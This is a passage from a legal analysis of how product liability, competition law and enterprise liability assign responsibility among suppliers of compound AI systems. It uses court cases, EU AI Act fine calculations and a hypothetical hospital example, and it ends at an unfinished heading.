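*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American ruling on an AI model as a component. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, together with Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims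 concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

Google had not sold the app, so the claim against it depended on the rule for component makers. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), the judge found it sufficient to allege that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and had given the app's developer access to essential technical infrastructure. If true, these allegations meant that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app.

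According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Character.AI's technology began inside Google before Character.AI became a separate company. Google later licensed the technology, hired key engineers and supplied cloud services. But Google told Law360 that the companies were entirely separate and that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

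The judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true at this stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court ruled on Google's role. Because the judge relied on Google's alleged participation in the integration, the ruling was narrower than Garcia's lawyer made it sound by calling it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the digital infrastructure behind the app. A lab that sells the care home a standard subscription does much less than Google allegedly did, and the ruling offers little support for suing it over a combination it did not help design.

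### Judging software feature by feature

A court can assess a service's alleged defects one at a time, without deciding whether the entire service is a product. In November 2023 a federal judge in California ruled on a large group of lawsuits accusing Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner of making their platforms addictive to young people. The families who sued argued that the platforms were products, and the companies argued that they were not. The judge rejected both all-or-nothing positions and examined each alleged defect separately.

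The judge asked whether the feature at issue was more like a function of a physical product or more like ideas and content. Parental controls, age checks and tools for limiting screen time could support product claims. The judge blocked product claims about some other features, including recommendation algorithms, under a law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content.

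The ruling came before trial and decided only which claims could go forward. A month earlier, a California state judge handling similar lawsuits had rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims. The feature-by-feature method is therefore one court's approach and not a settled rule.

Examining one function at a time is still useful for a compound system. At the care home, a court could examine how the assistant reads doses without deciding whether its general health advice is also a product. Reading a dose and setting a dispenser looks like what a medical device does, while advice about sleep looks more like information.

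Like a risk assessment, the method can miss faults in how the parts interact. A court should therefore treat the connection between two parts as a feature that can have its own defect.

### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

People can also recover losses caused by AI without a product liability claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after booking.

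In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of" the airline's website (Low 2024), and that the company was responsible for all the information there. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees.

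Moffatt could recover lost money without any injury because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. But its reasoning is easy to apply to a model with added tools. A company that presents the combination to the public as part of its own service is responsible for what the combination tells people, no matter who built the parts. An employer whose careers page uses a chatbot could likewise be responsible if the chatbot gives a wrong application deadline, though the applicant would have trouble proving that they would otherwise have gotten the job.

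### The missed alert in the hospital

In the hospital chain, an update to the surgical risk score (System A) had moved a patient into the low-risk group, so the ward monitor (System C) did not alert staff to the patient's raised heart rate. If help came too late and the patient suffered brain damage, the EU directive would cover that injury.

Nobody sold the four systems as a unit, so a court would probably start by counting four products. These are the most plausible claims:

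| System | Possible defect | Main obstacle for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| A, surgical risk score | Its vendor changed the scores without a clear warning | The new score was more accurate |
| B, anaesthetic adviser | It suggested a less cautious dose because of the new score | The dose may not have contributed to the injury |
| C, ward monitor | It did not alert staff or detect that the scores had changed | It followed its design, and another vendor's update changed its input |
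| D, bed and discharge planner | It recommended discharge too early | It is irrelevant if the injury happened on the ward |

The court might also regard A as a component of C, because the two are interconnected. C's vendor would then be liable for A's defects if it had consented to the connection. The vendor probably did consent if C's instructions name A's score as an input, and its validation of C with those scores also suggests consent. It probably did not consent if C has only a general data port that the hospital connected to A. But proving consent may not help the patient much, since it is hard to call a more accurate score a defect.

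The claim that C itself was defective is stronger. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to prevent it. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and C is also an alarm. Courts must also consider how other products can be expected to affect C, and risk scores change from time to time. C could have rejected scores from an untested version of A, or used the tighter threshold until its vendor had tested those scores.

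C's vendor could reply that C was safe when sold and became unsafe only because of A's update. The directive allows this defence unless the defect comes from software, updates or certain other causes within the control of C's manufacturer. If the hospital connected the systems on its own, A's update was outside that control. The patient's best answer is that C already lacked a version check when it was sold. That seems persuasive, because a vendor that bases alarm thresholds on another company's score should expect the score to change.

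A's vendor could also be liable. If it released the update without explaining how the scores would shift, even though it knew that hospitals fed the score into other devices, a court could find its instructions inadequate. The patient could sue both vendors, and if both were liable, each might have to pay the full damages.

Whether the hospital counts as a manufacturer depends on what it built. Connecting the systems as their manuals describe would probably not make it one. But if its staff wrote a program that converts A's percentages into C's risk groups, that program could be a product the hospital developed for its own use, and possibly the defective one. Public funding would not exempt the hospital. The patient could also sue it for negligent treatment under national law, whether or not it is a manufacturer.

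The new directive may not cover every system in the chain. If the hospital bought A and C in 2025, the 1985 law still applies to them, and uncertainty about whether that law covers stand-alone software could become a serious obstacle to the patient's claim. B would be easier to bring under the 1985 law because it is part of an anaesthesia workstation, a physical product. A substantial modification after 8 December 2026 would probably bring the modified system under the new directive. The test for substantial modification largely follows product safety law, so uncertainty about which AI updates are substantial could also affect the patient's compensation.

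If an American court followed section 5, A's vendor would be liable for a sound score only if the vendor had substantially participated in designing the combination, for example by helping to set C's thresholds. If the court also adopted the Navy equipment rule, C's vendor might have to warn the hospital about changed scores, provided that C needed a surgical risk score to work as intended. The fishing boat case would not apply, because the patient is claiming for an injury, not for damaged property. Under the feature-by-feature method, the court could focus on how C's threshold was set, since C measured the patient's heart rate correctly.

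## How competition law decides that several companies are one actor

Suppose the vendors of the hospital's surgical risk score (System A) and ward monitor (System C) belong to the same medical software group. There are still two products, but it is less clear whether one actor or two made them. Competition law has well-developed tests for this. They help determine whether a ban on anticompetitive agreements applies, because such an agreement requires at least two independent actors. A company that tells its own sales department what to charge, for example, has not formed a cartel. In the EU, the tests also help determine who is liable, because a fine or a damages claim can extend to other companies in the same economic unit as the company that broke the rules.

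Counting as one actor can help or hurt a group of companies. The companies can't form an illegal agreement with each other, but they may have to pay for each other's infringements.

### A parent and its subsidiary in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company acting alone is subject only to section 2, which requires at least a threat of monopoly.

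In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a parent company can conspire with a subsidiary it fully owns. Copperweld had bought Regal Tube, a maker of steel tubing, from a company that ran it as an internal division, and then moved the business into a new subsidiary. Regal's former president founded a rival, Independence Tube, and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier. Copperweld sent the supplier a warning letter, the supplier cancelled the order within two days, and Independence started nine months late.

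A jury cleared the supplier of conspiracy but found that Copperweld had conspired with its subsidiary, Regal. That left the two companies as the only alleged conspirators. The damages came to about $7.5 million after tripling, which the statute requires.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It reasoned that the law is strict about agreements because they combine decision-makers who would otherwise pursue their own interests, which deprives the market of independent choices. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, however, have "a complete unity of interest", like a team of horses with a single driver. The jury could consider whether the two companies had separate managers, offices and bank accounts, but the Court reasoned that these details didn't matter because the parent could take full control whenever it wanted.

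The Court also saw no meaningful difference between Regal as a division and Regal as a subsidiary. If the law punished corporate groups only when they used subsidiaries, they would turn those subsidiaries into divisions, as the liquor company Seagram had done after an earlier ruling.

The Court acknowledged that this rule leaves a gap. One large company can restrain trade as much as two smaller ones that agree to do so, yet section 1 covers only the agreement. The Court considered this a deliberate choice by Congress and pointed to the rules on mergers and monopolies as safeguards. It did not decide what happens when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary. *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability* describes the case law as clear for full ownership and unclear for anything less. It would therefore be unclear whether a cloud company that owned 40% of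 an AI lab counted as one actor with the lab.

### Football teams with a joint licensing company

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) concerned 32 separately owned football teams. The teams formed a joint company in 1963 to license their names and logos for caps, jerseys and other goods. For decades it licensed several manufacturers at once. In December 2000 the teams authorised it to grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive licence for all 32 teams' headwear. American Needle, a manufacturer that lost its licence, sued.

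The teams argued that they were a single enterprise, at least for licensing. Two lower courts agreed, and the appeals court reasoned that no team can produce a football game alone.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Each team owns its trademarks and competes with the others for fans, players and staff. To a hat maker, the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are two potential suppliers of trademarks. The joint company had its own management, but the teams controlled its licensing decisions, and each team considered its own profits as well as the joint company's. The Court therefore treated those decisions as agreements between "independent centers of decisionmaking".

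The teams' need to cooperate did not change this. As the Court put it, "a nut and a bolt can only operate together", but an agreement between their manufacturers is still an agreement. The Court did not find the exclusive licence illegal. It left a lower court to decide whether the restraint was reasonable, and that court could count the need to cooperate in the teams' favour.

*American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) describes *American Needle* as the converse of the earlier cases. The football league looked like one actor but contained many, whereas in *Copperweld* two apparent actors were one.

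Companies can count as one actor even when one does not fully own the others. The opinion cites a 1975 case about a bank in Atlanta that used formally separate banks as its suburban branches. The law limited how much of their stock the Atlanta bank could own, but friendly shareholders held much of the rest. The suburban banks used its logo and services, and it closely oversaw their operations. The Court did not require these banks to compete with each other, because nobody had set them up as competitors.

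### Undertakings in EU law

The EU bans anticompetitive agreements between undertakings, and a single undertaking can consist of several companies. In *Viho* (1996), the pen maker Parker had forbidden its wholly owned national subsidiaries to supply customers in other member states. A Dutch wholesaler complained, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban did not apply, because the subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide how to act on the market.

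In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court used the same idea to hold a parent liable for its subsidiaries' cartel. As Cauffman (2022) explains in *Case C-882/19 Sumal SL v. Mercedes Benz Trucks España SL*, the parent is responsible if the subsidiary essentially follows the parent's instructions rather than deciding independently how to behave on the market. The economic, organisational and legal links between the two help to show this.

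If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, the EU Court of Justice presumes that the parent has decisive influence over it, and the parent has to prove otherwise. According to Clifford Chance's *Client briefing on the Sumal judgment* (2021), the presumption now extends to ownership of the voting rights. A parent will rarely be able to prove that it let a wholly owned subsidiary act independently, but EU law at least allows it to try, whereas US law always treats the two companies as one actor.

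The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) extended liability in the other direction, from parent to subsidiary. Sumal, a Spanish company, had bought two trucks from a Spanish subsidiary of Daimler. The European Commission later found that Daimler had colluded on prices with fourteen other truck producers. Sumal sued the subsidiary for about €22,000, and a court in Barcelona dismissed the claim because the Commission's decision did not mention the subsidiary.

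The Court of Justice held that a victim can sue the subsidiary if it proves two things:

- Economic, organisational and legal links unite the subsidiary and its parent.
- A specific link connects the subsidiary's business with the subject of the parent's infringement.

Sumal could normally prove the second by showing that the cartel concerned the same products the subsidiary sold. The companies in the economic unit are then jointly and severally liable, so the victim can claim the whole loss from any of them. The subsidiary may dispute that it belongs to the unit, but not an infringement the Commission has already established.

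The second condition prevents every company in a large group from becoming liable for everything. It also makes an undertaking's boundaries depend on the activity in question. Mondaq's *The Sumal Judgement* highlights as new the idea that one parent can belong to several economic units, with different subsidiaries in each.

*The Court of Justice's Sumal Judgment*, a legal commentary, points out that the subsidiary need not have known about the cartel. It predicts that victims will try suing sister companies next. It describes the second condition as unclear outside the facts of the case. A subsidiary that sells the affected product is covered, but one that only benefits from the infringement through payments within the group may not be.

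### Three ways to supply an AI agent

A court could apply three tests from these cases to AI suppliers: whether one company controls the others in fact, whether their interests are the same, and whether they make independent decisions on the market. Suppose one company sells employers a hiring agent that runs on a second company's model and uses a third company's search and calendar tools.

| Arrangement | Control in fact | Same interests | Independent decisions | Likely count |
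|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent fully owns all three companies | Yes | Yes | No | One actor |
| Three independent companies cooperate by contract | No | Only in part | Yes | Three actors |
| A dominant lab dictates the seller's technical settings | Over the software, not the business | Only in part | Yes, on prices and customers | Separate actors |

Within the group, the lab can give its sister company exclusive access to the model without making an agreement in the legal sense. To challenge this, a rival seller would have to rely on the rules against monopolies or, in the EU, abuse of a dominant position. But under the *Sumal* rule, if the parent had fixed the price of model access with a competing lab, an employer that bought overpriced access through the sister company could probably sue that company in the EU. The toolmaker would be a much less promising target if it only sold calendar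 software to dentists.

The independent companies remain separate even if none of their programs works without the others, like the makers of nuts and bolts. Forming a joint company would not necessarily make them one actor. For example, four recruitment vendors might put their candidate databases under a joint company, which then gives one lab exclusive access. If each vendor still owns its database and could license it alone, the arrangement closely resembles that of the football teams.

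The dominant lab is the hardest case. It might require every customer to use its safety filters and default instructions, prohibit some uses, and change these terms overnight. That would give the lab more control over how the hiring agent treats applicants than many parents have over a subsidiary's products. But the agent's seller still chooses its customers, sets its prices and keeps its profits. The test in *Akzo Nobel* concerns conduct on the market, so control over technical settings would probably not be enough to make the two companies one actor.

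The answer might change if the lab also set the seller's prices and decided which employers it could serve. The Atlanta bank case shows that a court may look beyond formal ownership, although that bank held shares in the branches and had set them up to serve its own business. A court should be cautious about going further, because if the lab and the seller counted as one actor, the lab could escape the ban on anticompetitive agreements by imposing such harsh terms.

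### Where the comparison with AI systems fails

These tests count companies, not software, so selling the toolmaker could turn one actor into two without changing the agent's risks to applicants. Companies with the same owner can also create separate risks. A group might sell a résumé screener and a payroll program that exchange no data. Assessing them together because they share a parent would add work without revealing much. In the hospital example, the four vendors would normally count as independent under competition law, so regulators applying it would have no reason to look for the risk that updating one system creates in another.

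In *American Needle*, the Court treated the teams' dependence on each other as irrelevant to whether they were one actor. For an AI risk assessment, that kind of dependence is the main reason to examine several parts together, so a compliance officer who copied the competition test would ignore the most useful evidence.

Counting a corporate group as one actor could weaken the AI Act. The recruitment vendor could argue that it needs no written supplier agreement with its sister lab, because a company in the same undertaking is not a third party. The vendor's engineers would still need the lab's test results and warnings about updates. The Act's definition of a provider refers to individual legal persons, which is a good reason to reject the argument.

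The *Sumal* method would be more useful to a regulator than the ownership tests alone, because it requires a link to the activity that caused the problem. In an investigation of the screener, it would cover the sister company that trained the underlying model but not the one that makes payroll software. The regulator would still have to decide separately which software to test.

### The maximum fine for a subsidiary

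The EU AI Act uses competition law's term "undertaking" in its rules on fines. *Chapter XII* caps the fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking", 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets.

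Suppose a recruitment vendor has a turnover of €100 million and belongs to a group with €20 billion. After the high-risk rules start to apply, it sells a screener without the required risk management. The maximum depends heavily on how the authority counts:

| How the authority treats the vendor | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| As an independent small mid-cap | €3 million | €3 million, the lower figure |
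| By its own turnover, without that protection | €3 million | €15 million, the higher figure |
| As part of the group's undertaking | €600 million | €600 million, the higher figure |

The last figure is 40 times the second and six times the vendor's annual turnover. As a subsidiary, the vendor would be unlikely to count as a small mid-cap, because EU definitions of company size normally include the staff and turnover of linked companies.

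### What the ILVA ruling suggests

The Court of Justice decided a similar question about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in February 2025. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept former customers' data for too long. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the case involved 350,000 customers. The prosecutor recommended a fine of 1.5 million Danish kroner based on the turnover of ILVA's whole group, but the trial court used only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner.

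The Court of Justice agreed with the prosecutor that "undertaking" in the GDPR's rules on maximum fines has its competition-law meaning. As McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* explains, the maximum is therefore based on the turnover of the whole economic unit. The Court relied on recital 150 of the GDPR, which refers to the competition rules.

The AI Act has no equivalent of that recital. A vendor facing a large fine could argue that lawmakers knew the GDPR's wording and chose not to repeat it, and that a penalty this severe needs a clear legal basis. If that argument succeeded, the maximum fine would be based on the vendor's own turnover.

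There are better arguments for the competition-law meaning. The AI Act's formula for fines is very similar to the GDPR's, and Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, expects that the ruling could set a precedent for the Act. The Act's rule on supervision, as worded in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also places several providers in one undertaking, which makes sense only if the word can cover more than one company. During the negotiations, Parliament had preferred "group of undertakings", which would have suggested that each company was a separate undertaking. A word should normally have the same meaning throughout a law, so the vendor should plan for a maximum of €600 million, though no court has yet confirmed it.

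Even then, someone has to decide which companies belong to the undertaking. McCann FitzGerald considers this the harder question in many cases, because there are no defined criteria. In October 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission used the turnover of LinkedIn's parent, Microsoft, to calculate a fine for LinkedIn. It did so over LinkedIn's objections, and the decision went to appeal. After *Sumal*, a vendor might also argue that its economic unit includes only the group's AI businesses. If those had a combined turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would fall to €60 million. Whether a court would accept this argument is uncertain, because *Sumal* concerned who must compensate a victim, not how to calculate a maximum fine.

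### From the maximum to the actual fine

The vendor's actual fine could be far below the €600 million maximum. In *ILVA*, the Court distinguished the maximum from the actual fine, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive in the individual case. The group's resources also affect the actual fine, because an amount that would ruin a small company might barely affect a subsidiary with a rich parent. Under the AI Act, the authority must also consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional, and the size and turnover of the company that committed it. A vendor that negligently left a gap in its documentation and repaired it quickly should pay far less than one that knowingly sold a discriminatory screener.

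If a sister company developed the model, the EU's AI Office supervises the vendor and can impose fines within the same limits. It can also impose daily penalties to enforce compliance. The text that the Council confirmed in May 2026 limits these to 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the later changes to the amendments as mainly technical. Based on average daily turnover, the limit for the vendor alone would be

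0.05 × €100 million / 365 = about €13,700 a day,

while the group's turnover would raise it to about €2.7 million. The sentence on daily penalties does not mention undertakings, so the case for using the group's turnover is weaker here than for ordinary fines.

A higher maximum fine also doesn't make the parent an offender. Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice’s Ruling on Parental Liability* notes that group turnover can count even if the other companies are not responsible for the infringement. The Californian and New York rules similarly count affiliates' revenue without giving the affiliates a developer's duties. In a cartel case, the Commission can hold the parent liable along with its subsidiary, but Article 99 of the AI Act contains no rule that makes the parent pay. If the authority fined the vendor €150 million and the group refused to help, the vendor might become insolvent.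 Rejected applicants would gain nothing from the fine, since the AI Office's fines go to the EU budget.

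## How enterprise liability makes several companies answer as one

Winning a lawsuit may not help rejected applicants if the vendor has no money. Enterprise liability would let them claim from other companies too, because it treats companies that run one business together as one company when that business causes harm. Courts developed it for companies with a common owner. Some scholars and an EU expert group would extend it to independent companies that jointly supply one technology, as the suppliers of a compound AI system often do.

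### Ten taxi companies and one owner

Limited liability normally means that shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. In *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947), the American corporate lawyer Adolf Berle questioned how far this protection should go. He argued that a corporation takes its "being from the reality of the underlying enterprise" (quoted in McGaughey, 2024, *Enterprise Law and the Eclipse of Corporate Law*). If several companies are really one business, a court could therefore treat them as one, even though they are separately incorporated.

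The New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) tested enterprise liability. William Carlton was a principal shareholder of ten taxi companies. Each company owned two cabs and carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance on each cab. After a cab owned by one of the companies, Seon, hit John Walkovszky, he sued Seon, its sister companies and Carlton (Caddell, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*). The complaint alleged that the companies operated as a single enterprise, sharing financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garaging (StudyBuddyPro, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*).

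Walkovszky argued that the sister companies' whole fleet was one business, so all its assets should be available to compensate him. His claim against Carlton went further, because it would have put a shareholder's personal wealth at risk. Only that claim was under appeal. New York's highest court held, by five votes to two, that if a company was part of a larger enterprise, the enterprise might be liable, but this would not make Carlton personally liable. To hold him liable, Walkovszky had to allege that the owners were running the business in their personal capacities, for example by moving their own money in and out of the companies as it suited them.

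The claim against the nine sister companies may not have been worth much. According to Keating's dissent in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, the companies owned nothing except the cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and creditors could not seize the valuable taxi licences.

Keating would have held Carlton liable for deliberately giving the companies too little capital and taking out their income. Carlton replied that the cabs had the insurance the law required. Keating answered that lawmakers had required it so that there would be at least a small fund for claims against owners who could afford no more. They had not meant, he said, to protect owners whose profits could have bought more insurance. Under his approach, shareholders would not be liable if the business could not afford more insurance, or if its funds were adequate at first but later shrank because of competition or unexpected claims.

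Walkovszky then amended the complaint to allege that Carlton and the other owners ran the fleet as individuals. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), the New York Appellate Division allowed that claim to proceed. The state's highest court affirmed, and the parties presumably settled.

Carlton's structure was small compared with the one the New York Supreme Court described in *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), where the owners had formed 150 taxi companies, apparently to limit what any accident could cost them. An AI developer could do much the same by placing each hiring agent in its own thinly funded subsidiary, or in one of the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose.

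### Signs that a group is one enterprise

Carlton was a person, but the owner of an AI subsidiary is usually another company. Strasser and Blumberg (2009), in *Legal Models and Business Realities of Enterprise Groups*, argue that the usual reasons for limited liability do not apply to such an owner:

- Small investors would otherwise have to check whether their fellow shareholders could pay. A parent often owns the whole subsidiary, so there are no other shareholders to check.
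- Small investors would have to watch the managers for excessive risks. A parent already controls those decisions.
- Small investors could not safely spread their money over many companies. A parent that adds a business to its group is making a management decision, not building a portfolio.

Critics of limited liability within corporate groups explain it as a historical accident. American lawmakers introduced limited liability when companies generally could not own other companies. After that changed around 1890, courts applied the same protection to parent companies without asking whether it still made sense. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) reports that scholars who usually disagree about the purpose of companies agree that limited liability within groups is unjustified or highly questionable.

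Strasser and Blumberg would first ask whether the companies are under common control and economically integrated. Shared administration, finance, staff and branding are further evidence. They would then ask whether the law at issue works better if it treats the group as one. The same group could therefore count as one enterprise for compensating patients but as several companies under another law.

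Texas appeals courts once used a more detailed checklist, which included shared offices and employees, centralised accounting, a common name, undocumented transfers of money and an unclear division of profits. Some of these signs deserve more weight than others. Two AI subsidiaries may share a payroll department just to save money, while undocumented transfers may mean someone is moving assets out of a victim's reach.

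### Courts that keep companies separate

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that owning and controlling a subsidiary was not enough to make a parent company pay for cleaning up the subsidiary's chemical plant. The government had to justify "piercing the corporate veil", which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owner because the owner abused that separation. Strasser and Blumberg object that the Court never asked whether this requirement served the statute's aim of making polluters pay.

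Under *Bestfoods*, however, a parent is also directly liable if it ran the plant itself, in particular the operations that caused the pollution. The AI equivalent would be a parent whose engineers decide which tests a subsidiary's screener must pass and when it goes live. A claimant could sue that parent for its own negligence without having to show that the two companies are one. Oxford Law Blogs describes a similar trend in the UK, Canada and Australia, where courts hold parents liable for how they supervise their subsidiaries.

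The Texas Supreme Court rejected the broader theory in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong* (2008). A five-year-old boy had died in a house fire, and his parents blamed a lighter with a defective child-resistant mechanism, according to Whitaker Chalk (2009). SSP Partners, which had sold such lighters, wanted the importer, Gladstrong USA, to cover its costs. It argued that Gladstrong USA and a Hong Kong company that designed the lighter's safety wheel were one business.

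In *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments (USA) Corp* (2008), the court held that a company does not have to pay what another company owes just because both belong to one business enterprise (FindLaw). A claimant must prove that the corporate form was abused to achieve an unfair result (LexPlug). The court still sent the case back to decide whether Gladstrong USA was itself at fault.

Legal Backgrounder (2009) called Texas the only state whose highest court had clearly discarded the theory, while courts in several others applied it routinely. Acceptance elsewhere is also limited. In *Mortimer v. McCool* (2021), a permanently injured person tried to collect a judgment from a sister company of one of the liable businesses. Pennsylvania's highest court recognised "a narrow form" of enterprise liability but did not apply it in that case, according to Rosenberg Martin's *Pennsylvania Supreme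 Court Recognizes Both Enterprise Liability And Reverse-Veil Piercing*. Eckert Seamans' *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Recognizes “Enterprise Liability” Theory* (2021) reports that fewer than a third of states recognise this kind of claim and that the court reserved it for "great injustice and inequity".

Business groups had urged the court to reject the theory altogether. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Mortimer v. McCool* fairly describes the outcome as the rejection of an "expansive" version, but future claimants can still rely on the narrow version.

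### The common enterprise test in consumer protection

US consumer protection law is less strict about treating companies as separate. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sues over deceptive business practices, courts can hold each company in a "common enterprise" liable for the deception of the others. Courts consider common control, shared offices and officers, mixed funds, joint advertising, and whether the owners did business through what an appeals court in 1964 called a "maze of interrelated companies". If the FTC proves a common enterprise, it does not have to pierce the corporate veil as well.

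Treating several companies as one makes sense for frauds that operate through shell companies, since the owners could otherwise empty one company and continue with the next. Some courts have described the test more broadly. In *FTC v. Network Services Depot* (2010), a federal appeals court said that "strongly interdependent economic interests" could show a common enterprise. Out of context, that phrase could cover a lab and a recruitment vendor whose only product runs on the lab's model. But the same people typically run all the companies in these cases, so an ordinary supply contract is unlikely to be enough to show a common enterprise.

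### Proposals for companies without a common owner

David Vladeck, who once led the FTC's consumer protection work, proposed a version of this test for AI in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). If a driverless car crashed and nobody could explain why, he would let a court hold the companies that designed, programmed and built it jointly liable. The companies would need to have worked towards a common end, but they would not need common ownership or control. The injured person would not have to find out whether a sensor, a map or a line of code caused the crash.

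An expert group advising the European Commission drew a narrower line in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). Its rule would apply when companies cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide different elements of a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that at least one element caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which element, the companies would be jointly and severally liable. The group listed three criteria for recognising such a unit:

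- joint or coordinated marketing of the elements
- how far the elements depend on each other technically and work together
- how specific or exclusive the combination is

In the group's example, a burglar enters a smart home and the alarm system does not alert the police. Four companies supplied the alarm, the smart home equipment, its installation and the underlying digital platform, and they had contracts on how their products would work together and be marketed. If no outside event explains the failure, the owner could sue all four.

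In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose a different rule for each of three situations. If a company delegates a task to software that decides independently, the company would answer for the software much as an employer answers for an employee. If people and software produce a decision together and nobody can separate their contributions, a form of enterprise liability would apply to the network behind the decision. If many systems interact in ways that nobody can trace to any organisation, an industry-financed fund would compensate the victims.

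In hiring, the first regime would suit a screener that rejects applicants by itself, and the second would suit a recruiter who decides with the assistant's notes. This matches liability to how the harm arose. However, one rejection could involve both, and the applicant might have to learn a lot about the decision before knowing which regime to use.

The EU did not adopt the expert group's rule. The new product liability directive makes companies jointly and severally liable only if each is liable in its own right. Its rule on connected components can give the victim a claim against the main manufacturer, but does not make the component makers liable for each other. The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive had no rule on such units either.

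### The hospital and a bundle of the same systems

Suppose a vendor bundles the hospital's four systems, which include software from three other companies, and sells them as "SafeSurgery". The criteria give different results for this bundle than for the same systems unbundled.

| Criterion | Systems the hospital connected itself | SafeSurgery bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between suppliers | None that the example mentions | Yes, by contract |
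| Joint marketing | No | Yes |
| Technical interdependence | High, because three systems use another's output | High |
| Exclusive combination | Low if they accept data from other products | High if they work only with each other |
| One unit? | Probably not | Very likely |

The rule matters for bundles that look like one company's product but contain the work of several. If the vendor had developed all four systems itself, the patient would have to sue only one manufacturer even without the rule.

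Even for SafeSurgery, the expert group's rule might not help the patient whose ward monitor (System C) gave no alert. The rule still requires at least one element to have caused the harm in a way that triggers liability. The records could show exactly how the updated risk score (System A) led C to use its looser threshold, and the vendors would agree on what each product had done but not on whether either was defective. The rule would help much more if the logs were missing and A's vendor said that A had sent a score, while C's vendor said that none had arrived.

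### Whether cooperating companies should answer together

The patient cannot inspect the software, did not choose the suppliers and may be too ill to investigate. The suppliers can keep logs, test the connections between their products and agree in advance who will pay if something fails. Joint liability also gives them a reason to keep logs that identify the faulty part. Without it, a supplier may benefit from poor records, because a patient who cannot show which part failed may recover no damages.

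Joint liability also removes an advantage of splitting a product among several companies. A company that builds all of SafeSurgery cannot avoid paying by saying that the fault may lie in another of its own modules, so it would be odd if four companies that build it together could avoid paying by blaming each other.

Under enterprise liability, a careful supplier may have to pay for harm caused by a careless one. It could try to recover the money from the others, but that won't help if the company at fault is insolvent. Contracts do not always solve this. A three-person company that makes a calendar plug-in can hardly negotiate with a large lab, and the lab's standard terms may make the small company bear the loss. If insurers won't cover that risk at a reasonable price, small suppliers may leave the market, and the companies that remain will be fewer and larger.

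Shared liability can also weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose four suppliers expect to split every loss equally. One of them could spend €30,000 on a test that would reduce the expected losses by €80,000. If it had to bear the whole loss, it would run the test. If it bears only a quarter, the test saves it

€80,000 / 4 = €20,000,

so it loses €10,000 by being careful. A contract that makes the supplier at fault pay the whole loss would restore the incentive, but only if the suppliers can later establish who was at fault.

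The case for joint liability is strongest when companies have chosen to sell a combination together, because they can negotiate, share logs and price the risk beforehand. It is weak for a lab whose public interface anyone can use, since the lab may not know that a particular combination exists. Vladeck's "common end" could include such a lab. The expert group's requirement of cooperation would probably exclude it, which makes the group's version better suited to AI systems with many suppliers. A fair rule should also release a supplier that proves its own part worked correctly, because the supplier can provide that proof much more easily than the patient can.

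### Workday as the employers' agent

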